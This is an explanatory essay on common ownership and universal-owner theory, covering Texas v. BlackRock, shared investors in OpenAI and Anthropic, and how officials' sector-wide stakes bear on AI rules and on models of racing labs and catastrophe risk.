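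### How shareholders might influence managers

At a Federal Trade Commission hearing in 2018, Commissioner Noah Phillips asked researchers "whether a clear mechanism of harm can be identified". Index funds own a few percent of thousands of companies, and their managers have little time to think about the prices of particular products. But Shekita (2022) collected thirty cases in which common owners intervened by voting, talking to management or influencing executive pay. In one, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street voted against Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who reportedly wanted DuPont to grow faster, presumably at the expense of competitors in which the three also held shares.

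Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) proposed that common owners can soften competition just by approving executive pay that barely depends on results. Pay tied to performance gives a chief executive a reason to cut costs. Lower costs make it profitable to cut prices, which hurts rivals. An investor who owns shares in only one firm welcomes this, but an investor who owns shares in all of them gains much less, and so has little reason to object when a board proposes generous pay with weak ties to performance.

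In one study, chief executives' wealth depends less on their firm's performance where common ownership is higher. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of common ownership goes with a 10.5% drop in that dependence. The same pattern appears when a firm's competitors join the S&P 500. Index funds must then buy the competitors, so common ownership rises for reasons unrelated to the firm's own pay policy. This is good evidence that common ownership weakens incentives, though it can't show whether investors want that result or are just inattentive. Customers lose either way, because a poorly run firm has higher costs and may charge more even if its margin stays the same.

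### When shared owners pay for more research

Common ownership can also benefit the public, most plausibly by encouraging research. A firm that makes a discovery seldom keeps all the gains, because competitors read its papers, hire its staff and copy its product. It therefore spends less on research than would be best for society. An owner who also holds shares in the competitors gets some of those gains back.

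In the earlier example, X gives Y's profit a weight of 0.47. Suppose a research project would lose X $1 million, while Y would gain $7 million from what it learned and lose $3 million in sales, a net gain of $4 million. X would reject the project if it counted only its own profit. With the profit weight, the project is worth −$1 million + 0.47 × $4 million, or about $0.9 million, so X goes ahead. Now suppose another project would earn X $1 million, teach Y nothing and take $4 million in profit from Y. X would go ahead if it counted only its own profit, but with the profit weight the project is worth about −$0.9 million, so X drops it.

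In a general model of firms that do research to cut their costs, López and Vives (2019) found that more common ownership raises both research and output only if enough of the benefit spills over to competitors. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2025) extended the analysis to firms in many industries. In data on US companies, they found that common ownership goes with less innovation when firms sell similar products and more when they use similar technology. In European manufacturing, Gibbon and Schain (2023) found that common ownership goes with both more citation-weighted patents and higher markups, so buyers may pay for the extra research. *Characteristics Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds that common ownership can also change the outcome through product design.

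Leading AI developers are close on both measures. They sell similar chatbots and coding tools to the same customers and build them with similar methods, which spread quickly as researchers change jobs. Shared investors might therefore want labs to spend more on methods that every lab can copy and less on winning customers from one another, but it is hard to guess which effect is larger.

Venture capitalists can act on such preferences more directly than index funds. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) found that venture investors who backed more than one drug startup held back projects, withheld funding and redirected research at the startups that had fallen behind. Research became more efficient because the startups no longer duplicated each other's work, but patients may have ended up with fewer competing drugs.

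### Texas v. BlackRock

In the largest legal test of common ownership, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal producers to reduce output. According to the states, the three together owned between 30.4% and 34.1% of each listed company mining in the South Powder River Basin in Wyoming. Those companies produced about 63% of the basin's coal in 2022.

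The market's concentration index was around 2,400, and the states argue that it would rise by more than 2,000 if the listed companies merged. A merger is the same as a profit weight of one between every pair of them, so a weight of 0.5 would add more than 1,000 points. The states did not calculate profit weights. They cite votes against coal company directors, the investors' membership in climate groups, and production figures that they say show listed companies cutting output while privately owned producers did not. That comparison is useful, but private companies differ from listed ones in many ways besides their shareholders. According to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, BlackRock answers that production fell because coal-fired power plants were buying less.

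On August 1, 2025, the judge let the main federal claims proceed. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the judge reasoned that the states had plausibly alleged that the investors bought large stakes and used them to press for less coal, so at this stage the investors could not rely on the legal protection for passive shareholders. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had backed the states' reading of the law in May, while stressing that ordinary index investing is legal.

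Vanguard settled in February 2026, denying that it broke the law. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, to stay out of groups that set output or emissions targets, and for five years to vote its US funds' shares "solely to further the financial interests of investors in those funds". The Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) lists thirteen states as parties. BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March they asked the judge to throw out much of it, arguing that electricity buyers are too far removed from the coal market to claim damages, and they repeated the argument in May. The Climate Litigation Database listed no ruling on the request as of September.

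The two sides are exchanging evidence, and the target for a trial is 2028, according to NTD's *Vanguard, World’s 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States*. The Texas attorney general's office, which leads the case, will change hands before then because the Democrat Nathan Johnson won the November 2026 election, as Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reported.

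The verdict may not settle the economists' dispute, because the states say the investors acted together to cut coal output and did so because of climate commitments, while the profit-weight theory requires neither an agreement nor a climate motive. Vanguard's promise to vote only for its investors' financial interests would not stop it from acting on profit weights, because an investor with shares in every listed coal producer profits when coal is scarce.

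### Shared owners in AI

Venture capital firms used to avoid backing two direct competitors. Now at least 95 investors, including Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, have money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to data from PitchBook, a database of private investments, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). That is about 40% of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. Sound Ventures, one of the first to invest in both, got permission from both chief executives. The count doesn't show how much of each company the 95 investors own or whether they have votes, and nobody can calculate a profit weight without those figures.

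Anthropic, which went public on November 19, 2026, shows the difference between owning a company and controlling it. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%. Both sell rival models, but their shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. In the formula, v is therefore zero for Amazon and Google, so their stakes give Anthropic's managers no reason to compete less hard against Gemini.

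The stakes affect Google's own decisions. If Gemini wins a customer from Anthropic and $10 million of profit moves with it, Google loses $1.34 million on its Anthropic shares and gains $8.66 million overall. Its profit weight on Anthropic is therefore 0.134, which weakens its motive to compete but does not remove it. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Google also keeps a fee when customers buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through Google's cloud service. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including those of Amazon and Microsoft, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

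Even modest profit weights could matter. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, puts the concentration index for AI models at about 1,150, based on usage through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many developers' models. US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If every pair of developers had a profit weight of 0.1, the modified index would be about 2,035. That weight is probably too high for the market as a whole, which includes Chinese developers that may share few owners with the American labs.

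Competition authorities have mostly looked for control. Tech Policy Press notes that Britain's regulator decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or Amazon's with Anthropic as mergers. Deciding whether Amazon can run Anthropic leaves open whether Amazon wants it to do well.

### From shareholder to regulator

A regulator with a sector-wide stake has much the same interest as a common owner, but exercises power by making rules rather than voting shares. The profit-weight formula applies with v set to 1, because an official who decides alone has all the control. The weight on Y is then y / x, the fraction of Y that the official owns divided by the fraction of X. It is zero for Official A, who owns shares only in X, and one for Official B, who has equal sums in X, Y and Z, three firms of equal size.

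Suppose X and Y ask B's agency to approve a merger that would let them raise prices. B gains on both, and probably on Z, which can then raise its prices too. B would benefit in the same way from a licensing rule that kept new AI companies out of the market. A would also like both decisions, but B has more to lose if the agency insists on competition, because hard competition among the three firms lowers the profits of all B's holdings in the industry.

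Economists disagree most about how shareholders with a few percent of the votes get managers to compete less. That question doesn't arise for an official who signs the rule, but it partly applies to an adviser like Sacks, whose critics would have to show that his advice changed a decision. Rules also pass through other officials, public comment and the courts, so even a department head seldom has a v of 1.

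The evidence on common ownership does not show that an official with a sector-wide stake makes different decisions, because researchers measured fares, cereal prices and executive pay. The profit weight also doesn't measure how strong a motive is, since B and a fund with $100 billion spread over the same three firms both have a weight of one.

Fund managers gain less than their holdings suggest. If a fund company charges 0.05% a year and a policy adds $100 million to the value of its clients' shares, the company earns an extra $50,000 a year in fees. By contrast, B keeps all of the $30,000 gain from the electricity policy, before tax.

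An official, unlike a fund manager, is also supposed to weigh customers' interests from the start. A fund manager's job is to increase the portfolio's value, and common ownership becomes a problem only when that gain comes at customers' expense.

José Azar has argued that an economy can't fully have diversified investors, companies that follow their shareholders' wishes and strong competition all at once. Governments have an easier choice, because their officials need power but don't need to own shares in the industry. An official who recuses keeps the stake without the power, much like Google with its nonvoting shares in Anthropic.

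Common owners in the Cournot model gain when their firms produce less, but an official can also raise an industry's value by helping it grow, for example with cheap land, cheap electricity or export licenses. B would profit both from a merger that makes AI services more expensive and from a subsidy that doubles their use, so we can't infer from the airline studies whether B's stake would lead to more AI or less.

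## Universal owners: when harm comes back to the portfolio

A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that harm caused by one of its holdings affects the others. For example, an investor who owns factories and shops as well as AI companies bears part of the cost when data centers push up electricity bills. In theory, such an investor should want to prevent the harm, even at some cost to the company that causes it.

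The term "universal owner" dates from the 1990s, and *Pension Funds as Universal Owners* (2011) traces it to Robert Monks and Nell Minow. A passage from their 1996 book, quoted in Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), already separates whole-market owners from sector-wide ones. They wrote that pension funds can concern themselves with vocational education, pollution and retraining, but "an owner with a perspective limited to a particular company or industry" would see these as unacceptable expenses. Someone who owns shares in every steelmaker is protected against the failure of any one of them, but has little more reason to pay for cleaner air than someone who owns a single mill.

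Hawley and Williams (1997) showed in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* that the idea had become practical because, by the 1990s, pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions together owned more than half the shares of the 1,000 largest US companies. In a 2000 book, they described a universal owner as an institution that holds a cross section of the economy for the long term and trades mostly to keep up with its index. Such an owner can't easily sell its shares in a polluter, so it has to put up with the pollution or use its votes to oppose it.

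Some large investors have adopted the idea. In 2017 the head of Japan's government pension fund said that its returns depended mainly on the whole market rather than on individual companies, and that it would hire social and environmental experts to try to improve the market's return.

### Condon's oil companies

In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) illustrates the theory with a hypothetical in which BlackRock, the largest asset manager, forces ExxonMobil and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, mostly by producing less oil. Each company's share price falls by 20% as a result, and BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on the two holdings, which implies that they were worth about $31.5 billion.

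Condon estimated the benefit with DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that links emissions to warming and warming to economic output. She ran it once with emissions on their usual path and once with 1% of industrial emissions removed every year through 2100. She then added up the difference in climate damage over 100 years, discounting future damage at 7% a year, and assumed that a portfolio spread across the economy loses value in proportion to the damage to the economy. On these assumptions, BlackRock would avoid $9.7 billion of damage to its portfolio, for a net gain of $3.4 billion after costs.

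The calculation leaves out concern for the planet and for people who don't own shares, so it gives even a purely selfish investor a reason to cut pollution. But the gain would disappear if the two share prices fell by 31% instead of 20%. Condon calls the example an oversimplification.

She thinks the theory helps explain why investors press oil companies on climate. By 2019 more than 360 investors with $34 trillion in assets had joined Climate Action 100+, a group that asks companies to set emissions targets. Shareholders with concentrated stakes give climate proposals less support than diversified institutions do. That fits her account, because cutting emissions at a company's expense benefits only those who also own other things. But institutions may also be responding to their clients' views or to public pressure, and the voting pattern alone can't separate these motives.

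Condon doesn't think universal owners can be relied on to protect the public interest. Cutting oil production raises the price of oil, much as a carbon tax would, but the extra money goes to the companies instead of the government. Investors might therefore prefer to restrict supply themselves to head off a tax. She also doubts that such decisions should be made by a financial firm that voters can't remove.

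### Gordon's narrower case

Gordon argues that index funds should use their votes to reduce systematic risk, the risk that remains however widely investors spread their money, rather than to improve the performance of individual companies.

His example of a pointless effort is an index fund helping Burger King run its restaurants better. Burger King would probably take customers from McDonald's, which the fund also owns, so the fund would gain little or nothing. But if an activist investor urges a bank to take bigger risks for bigger profits, and the bank's failure could bring down other banks, an index fund should consider siding with the bank's cautious managers, because a collapse like Lehman Brothers' in 2008 damages nearly everything the fund owns.

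Gordon names climate change and financial instability as suitable targets and, more tentatively, adds social instability. For instance, a fund might support managers who resist layoffs at some cost to profit if it judged that mass layoffs threatened social stability. He expects funds to mostly respond to other shareholders' proposals, since an index fund that charges tiny fees can't afford to study every company. Such a fund can vote for better disclosure, which helps markets price the risk.

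Because systematic risks harm workers and consumers as well as shareholders, Gordon sees no conflict between investors' interests and society's. This is the main difference from common ownership, where shared owners may profit from higher prices. It also makes his proposal modest. In Condon's example, BlackRock gives up billions of dollars on two companies to gain more elsewhere, while Gordon would have index funds mainly vote against recklessness and for more information.

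### When competitors make up the difference

Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, doubt that Condon's plan would work, because other companies can replace the oil that ExxonMobil and Chevron leave in the ground. Many of these companies are outside BlackRock's influence. Governments own Saudi Aramco and other large producers, and about 9,000 independent companies produce 83% of US oil.

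BlackRock loses money on its oil shares whether or not global emissions fall ($6.3 billion in the table), but it avoids climate damage only if they do.

| Share of the cut that competitors replace | Climate damage avoided | BlackRock's net result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.7 billion | +$3.4 billion |
| 35% | $6.3 billion | about zero |
| 50% | $4.85 billion | −$1.45 billion |
| All | none | −$6.3 billion |

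Kahan and Rock cite a study that estimated the replacement at around 50%, which would turn Condon's gain into a loss. But they also cite larger emissions figures for the two oil companies, 2.1% and 1.4% of the global total, whereas Condon's 1% reduction implies a combined share of only 2.5%. With Kahan and Rock's figures, a 40% cut would remove 1.4% of global emissions. If the benefit rose in proportion, it would be about $13.6 billion, and BlackRock would gain about $500 million even with half the cut replaced. Nobody knows whether the plan would make money, and a fund manager would need a good forecast of the oil market to find out.

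Rick Alexander, founder of the advocacy group The Shareholder Commons, argued that investors needn't worry about irresponsible competitors, because other universal owners hold shares in those too. Condon similarly says that cuts must cover a large part of an industry and that investors form coalitions for this reason. This is a reasonable answer for competitors listed on stock exchanges, but it doesn't address Saudi Aramco.

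Some cuts give competitors no opening to pollute more. ExxonMobil could, for example, install energy-saving windows in its offices that didn't quite pay for themselves. Kahan and Rock also consider a 4% cut that costs the company nothing because the abandoned projects were barely profitable. On Condon's figures, BlackRock could gain $970 million from that cut without having to weigh one holding against another. Universal owners therefore have a clear reason to ask for cheap improvements, but these would prevent much less harm than the theory was meant to address.

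### One company at a time

Corporate law is a second obstacle. Directors must promote the value of their own company for the benefit of all its shareholders, and an ExxonMobil shareholder who owns nothing else would lose a fifth of the investment under Condon's plan. Kahan and Rock expect universal owners to avoid lawsuits by presenting every request as good for the company concerned, which rules out requests that obviously wouldn't benefit it.

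Condon replies that courts usually defer to directors who can point to any rational business purpose. Gordon adds that shareholders without control may vote as they like, and that big funds already accept losses at some companies for the sake of the portfolio. Because tailoring each vote would cost too much, they apply the same voting guidelines to every company, even though some would do better with an exception. These are good answers for votes on disclosure or board structure, but they are less convincing for an order to stop producing a profitable product, since the directors, not the shareholders, would have to carry it out and defend it.

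Asset managers also owe duties to clients whose interests conflict. A policy that benefits a BlackRock customer with a whole-market fund can hurt one with an energy fund. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, examined the twenty BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street index funds with the largest holdings in ExxonMobil. On plausible assumptions, many of these funds would lose money from a measure that hurt oil companies but lifted the stock market as a whole. Condon points out that a pension fund that pays all its members from one pool doesn't have this problem.

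At a fee of 0.05%, BlackRock's share of the $3.4 billion gain would be about $1.7 million a year, which would have to cover the research, the campaign and any lawsuits. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, also doubts that such campaigns would produce net gains after these practical frictions, and notes that diversified investors can deal in other ways with the harm their holdings do to one another.

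Universal owners also can't outvote a controlling shareholder, and Dharmapala and Khanna (2021) point out in *Controlling Externalities* that most companies around the world have one. Tallarita studied 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad global index. Among those outside the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, companies in which insiders own more than 20% of the shares make up 94% by weight.

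Tallarita worries that trust in index funds could weaken public support for climate laws. Miazad disputes a related charge, that the investor alliances displace regulation. She argues that Climate Action 100+ supports the law by helping companies comply with a growing body of climate rules. If she is right, the alliances depend on governments acting first, and they are a weaker substitute for regulation where governments have done little.

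### Asking AI companies for information

The same limits apply to investors who want to influence AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and is as close to a universal owner as any investor. In 2023 it published expectations on responsible AI, asking boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, to be open about it and to manage its risks.

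In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and on any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Norges Bank Investment Management and the British manager Legal & General voted for the proposal against the company's advice, and it won about 37% of the votes. That is a high share for a proposal that management opposes, but this one asked only for a report, which would have cost Apple little and given its competitors no advantage. It is therefore the kind of cheap improvement that Kahan and Rock expect universal owners to support.

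A demand that AI companies build fewer data centers or delay a product would be much closer to Condon's plan. Competitors, including private companies and Chinese developers in which index funds own little or nothing, could take their customers. Founders' shares at Alphabet and Meta carry extra votes, so outside investors can hardly win a vote against the founders. A manager who joined other investors in asking AI companies to limit their output could also expect legal accusations similar to those in the coal case brought by Texas and other states.

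### Harm that no portfolio contains

Even an investor who fully controlled every listed company would ignore some harm, because much of what matters to people doesn't affect any share price.

Much harm falls on individuals. Kahan and Rock give the example of illness caused by pollution, which lowers a portfolio's value only if it reduces the profits of companies in it. Companies can also pass losses on to customers. If a drought raises the cost of growing food, food companies may charge more, so households bear the loss instead of the portfolio. Tallarita adds that a company can protect itself without protecting anyone else, for instance by moving its offices away from a coast that floods.

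Owning a little of everything doesn't make up for this, because share ownership is very unequal. Gordon notes that the costs counted in a portfolio leave out people who own no shares, and that even shareholders have other interests. Someone with $10,000 in an index fund gains $1,000 from a policy that lifts the market by 10%, but is far worse off if the same policy eliminates their $60,000 job.

A universal owner's portfolio also leaves out unlisted businesses. Kahan and Rock observe that four listed companies account for nearly all US commercial flights, while private firms dominate accounting, legal services and restaurants. A universal owner would therefore favor airlines over restaurants even when that lowered total business profits. Similarly, if an AI company takes work from thousands of small accounting and law firms, the gain appears in an index fund but most of the loss doesn't.

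Even a broad fund does not cover the whole world. Tallarita studied BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds, which together held $1.4 trillion. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but they supplied only 8% of the revenue of the companies in these funds. Poorer countries are also more vulnerable to climate change. Even if companies bore local climate costs in proportion to their local sales, which is a generous assumption, the funds would bear less than half the climate costs that a geographically neutral fund would.

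Harm to later generations almost vanishes through discounting. Tallarita asks how much an investor who owns 1% of the economy would pay today to prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100. The investor's part of the benefit is $10 billion, and its value today is

$10 billion / (1 + r)⁷⁷

where r is the yearly discount rate and 77 is the number of years from 2023 to 2100. At 2%, the rate that most experts accept for society's decisions about climate, the result is about $2.2 billion. At 7%, the long-run return on stocks, it is about $55 million. Tallarita accepts that markets may discount climate damage at a lower rate, but he thinks one near the stock return more likely. Condon's plan still makes money at 7% because it reduces damage every year for a century and not only at the end, but damage late in the century adds very little to her total.

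### What the theory implies for officials

Several of the objections to universal-owner theory don't apply to officials. A safety rule applies to every company that sells in the country, so companies don't lose customers to domestic competitors by obeying it, though they may still lose some abroad to foreign ones. Officials don't need the consent of directors or controlling shareholders, and they don't manage funds with conflicting interests for clients. Universal-owner theory may therefore describe an official with a broad index fund better than it describes BlackRock, at least as an account of what would benefit the official financially.

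Suppose Official B has $300,000 spread over the whole AI industry, and Official C has $300,000 in a whole-market fund. For easy arithmetic, assume that AI companies are worth $20 trillion and all other listed companies $40 trillion. The officials must decide whether to adopt a lenient rule that would add $1 trillion to the value of the AI companies and cost everyone else $3 trillion, a net loss to the country of $2 trillion. How much C gains or loses depends on how much of the $3 trillion cost falls on listed companies.

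| Part of the $3 trillion cost that falls on listed companies outside AI | Official B | Official C |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | +$15,000 | −$10,000 |
| 40% | +$15,000 | −$1,000 |
| 25% | +$15,000 | +$1,250 |
| None | +$15,000 | +$5,000 |

If listed companies bear the whole cost, C has a strong reason to oppose the rule. If they bear 40% of it, C still has a reason to oppose the rule, but would lose only $1,000, a fifteenth of what B would gain. If they bear less than a third, C gains, even though the rule costs the country twice what it earns the AI companies. B gains $15,000 in every case because none of the losses fall on companies in B's portfolio.

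A sector-wide stake gives B a reason to restrain harm within the sector, but almost none to restrain harm outside it. If one AI company's careless product made customers distrust all AI companies, for instance, B would want a rule against such products, while Official A, who owns a single company, might hope that the damage fell mostly on competitors.

C's position also changes as the sector grows. Suppose AI companies were worth only $3 trillion and the rest of the market still $40 trillion. If a lenient rule raised AI companies' value by 5%, or $150 billion, and cost the other listed companies $1.2 trillion, as in the 40% row, C would lose about $7,300. With AI at $20 trillion, the same 5% adds $1 trillion and C loses only $1,000. With AI at $30 trillion, C gains about $1,300 and wants the same thing as B. These cases apply the break-even share to a harm that stays the same size while the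 sector grows.

That assumption may be wrong. If the harm grew in step with the value of AI companies, C's loss would grow too, and C would still oppose the rule. But share prices reflect expected profits, so the AI sector can double in value in a year without doubling its electricity use or the number of jobs it replaces. AI-related companies make up nearly half of the S&P 500, so an official who holds an ordinary index fund already has a much weaker financial reason to restrain the sector than they would have had when AI was a small part of the index.

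## Speed and catastrophic risk: what a sector-wide investor would prefer

An official with a stake in the whole AI sector gains when the industry becomes more valuable, but could have reason to want AI companies to move either faster or slower. Moving faster brings profits forward, but it may also raise the chance of a disaster that ruins every AI company and wipes out the official's whole stake.

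### Why labs race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Using more shortens the period, which leaves less time for safety research to make later, stronger models less dangerous. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, would destroy the value of all three labs, whichever one caused it.

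Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Gan calls this the lab's hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is danger added up over time. For small dangers, 1% of hazard is about one percentage point of probability. The hurdle for a racing lab is

0.25% (discounting) + 0.50% (hazard externality) + 7.5% (contest) = about 8.3% a month.

Discounting is the ordinary preference for getting money sooner, at 3% a year. The hazard externality arises because a lab that speeds up endangers all three labs but counts only the danger to itself. A lab therefore demands three times as large a reduction in hazard before it will slow down, 0.75% instead of 0.25%. The contest is the race for commercial leadership, in which Gan assumes that a single winner takes half of the industry's final value and that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds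 against a rival by 2.5.

Gan defines a common rule as a single research share, applied to every lab, that maximizes their combined profits. The table compares it with the race and with races in which only one of the two distorting forces operates. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own.

| | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
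|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or about 91% of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The two forces multiply each other, so neither has a single correct share. Averaging the two orders gives the contest a share of about 65%.

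These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and set the strength of the contest to produce that split, which largely guarantees that the contest looks important. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the common rule still cut it to 3.8%, but the contest's average share of the gap fell to 44%.

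### What an owner of every lab would choose

Suppose the three labs are X, Y and Z, and Official B owns the same fraction of each. If X wins the prize, B's gain on X equals B's loss on Y and Z, so B has no reason to hurry because of the contest. B also counts the danger to all three labs. Discounting is B's only remaining reason to hurry, so B's hurdle is 0.25% a month, and B would choose the common rule.

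Official A, who owns shares only in X, would also vote for a common rule over a race. Under the rule, each lab still has a one-third chance of the prize, and the industry survives 94% of the time instead of 25%. After discounting for the later arrival, each lab is worth about 3.3 times as much on average as in the race. In the 25% scenario, it is worth about a fifth more. A and B disagree only about exceptions, because A would do even better if the rule slowed Y and Z but left X free, while B would lose.

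B's preferred pace is probably still too fast for everyone else. The common rule leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe because it counts only the labs' losses, and Gan points out that it omits consumers and any harm beyond the labs. Other people would lose much more than the labs in a catastrophe, though they would also gain something from getting better AI sooner. Suppose society lost ten times as much as the labs in a catastrophe and gained twice as much from each month saved. Society's hurdle should then be a fifth of B's, or 0.05% a month.

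The number of labs also affects the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news page, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. An investor who owned every firm would stop the race once success had a negative expected value.

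In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs. Two labs use 11% of their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Four labs use 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%.

B therefore has two reasons to like a rule that leaves fewer labs in business. Such a rule eases the race between labs, and it lets the remaining ones charge more. The public also benefits from the added safety but pays the higher prices, so B's support is weak evidence that the rule is good.

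B can benefit when companies spend less on preventing everyday accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing companies that use the same AI provider, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally makes these companies spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, but someone who owns all the companies gains nothing when sales move between them. The AI provider may spend too little, because it can't collect the full benefit of a safer model. So B might want less spending on preventing chatbot accidents but more caution about catastrophes.

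### When labs would slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

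The firms can race, or they can pace, which means advancing together no faster than the threshold rises. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a constant yearly risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profit, and β is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. Suppose safety advances at half of top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30% a year, and a rival's progress reduces it by 20% a year. The cutoffs are then 5% and 15% a year.

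Below 5%, the firms race. Between 5% and 15%, either racing or pacing can last. If both firms are pacing, each holds back for fear of setting off a race, but if both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone. Above 15%, pacing can last but permanent racing can't, because even a firm whose rival never slows would gain by easing off for a while.

If B owned both firms, B would prefer pacing to racing once the hazard passed 5%, but the firms might keep racing until it reached 15%. Between those levels, B would want a rule or some other way to move the firms from racing to pacing. Below 5%, B would prefer racing, since a disaster in this model costs the owners only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about losses to society.

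Secrecy makes pacing harder to maintain. If a firm can develop in private for six months before its rival notices, it can work at top speed while the threshold rises at half that speed, gaining a lead worth three months of top-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who report on models before release.

### How venture stakes reward speed

In both models, investors hold ordinary shares and will wait years for a somewhat larger or safer profit. Venture capitalists have different incentives, because the partners who run a fund share in its profits but not in its losses.

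Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund that holds many AI companies, and the partners get 20% of any profit. Under a cautious policy, the fund would be worth $100 million when it closes, so the partners would get nothing. Under a fast policy, it would have an even chance of being worth zero or $200 million. The fund would still be worth $100 million on average, but the partners would get $20 million half the time, or $10 million on average.

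| Value of the fund when it closes | Average value | Partners' average pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million for certain | $100 million | $0 |
| Even odds of zero or $200 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| $120 million for certain | $120 million | $4 million |
| 30% chance of $200 million, otherwise zero | $60 million | $6 million |

The partners would prefer the last gamble to a certain $120 million, even though the gamble loses their investors $40 million on average. Their claim works like a stock option, which gains value when the share price rises and can't be worth less than zero.

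Spreading the fund over the whole industry doesn't remove this motive, because the fund still rises and falls with the industry. An official with this kind of claim on a sector-wide fund could gain from a policy that makes the whole AI industry's future riskier.

The motive is weaker in a fund that has already done well. If the same fund is now worth $300 million, the partners' claim is worth $40 million. A bet with a 30% chance of doubling the fund and a 70% chance of losing it all would lower their average pay to $30 million, so they would refuse it. Funds that bought into AI early and cheaply may well be in this position. Partners usually also have some of their own money in the fund, and a total loss would make it hard to raise another fund.

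Venture funds also prefer early returns. A typical fund is set up to last about ten years, and investors judge it by its annual return. Doubling the money in three years is a return of 26% a year, while doubling it in seven years is about 10%. A sector-wide rule that stretched takeoff from 18 to 69 months could push the most profitable sales of a fund's holdings past the end of the fund.

Impatience alone wouldn't make a sector-wide investor want a race. An investor who demands 20% a year would have a hurdle of about 1.5% a month in Gan's model, six times B's but less than a fifth of a racing lab's. On Gan's figures, this investor would choose a takeoff of 37 to 55 months, with a 12% to 33% chance of catastrophe. That takeoff would be much more dangerous than B's choice but still far slower than the race.

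Gan's model also leaves out the money that AI companies make along the way, including what chipmakers, data-center builders and software firms gain from faster demand. Suppose a common slowdown led labs to order fewer chips, and B's $300,000 in AI holdings fell by 10%, or $30,000. Considering only the portfolio, B would accept this loss if the slowdown lowered the chance of losing everything by more than ten percentage points. The common rule lowers that chance by 69 points in Gan's 75% scenario and by 21 points in the 25% scenario. But an official who thinks the danger at full speed is only 5% would prefer not to slow down.

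The risk of a smaller disaster could also lead B to prefer a slowdown, because a crash would hit all of B's holdings at once. If AI shares halved after a serious accident, B would lose $150,000, so cutting the chance of such a crash by 20 percentage points would be worth $30,000 to B.

### What a catastrophe costs the official personally

An official invested in the sector could also die in a catastrophe. The standard way to price this risk is to ask how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a figure that implies a typical American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death.

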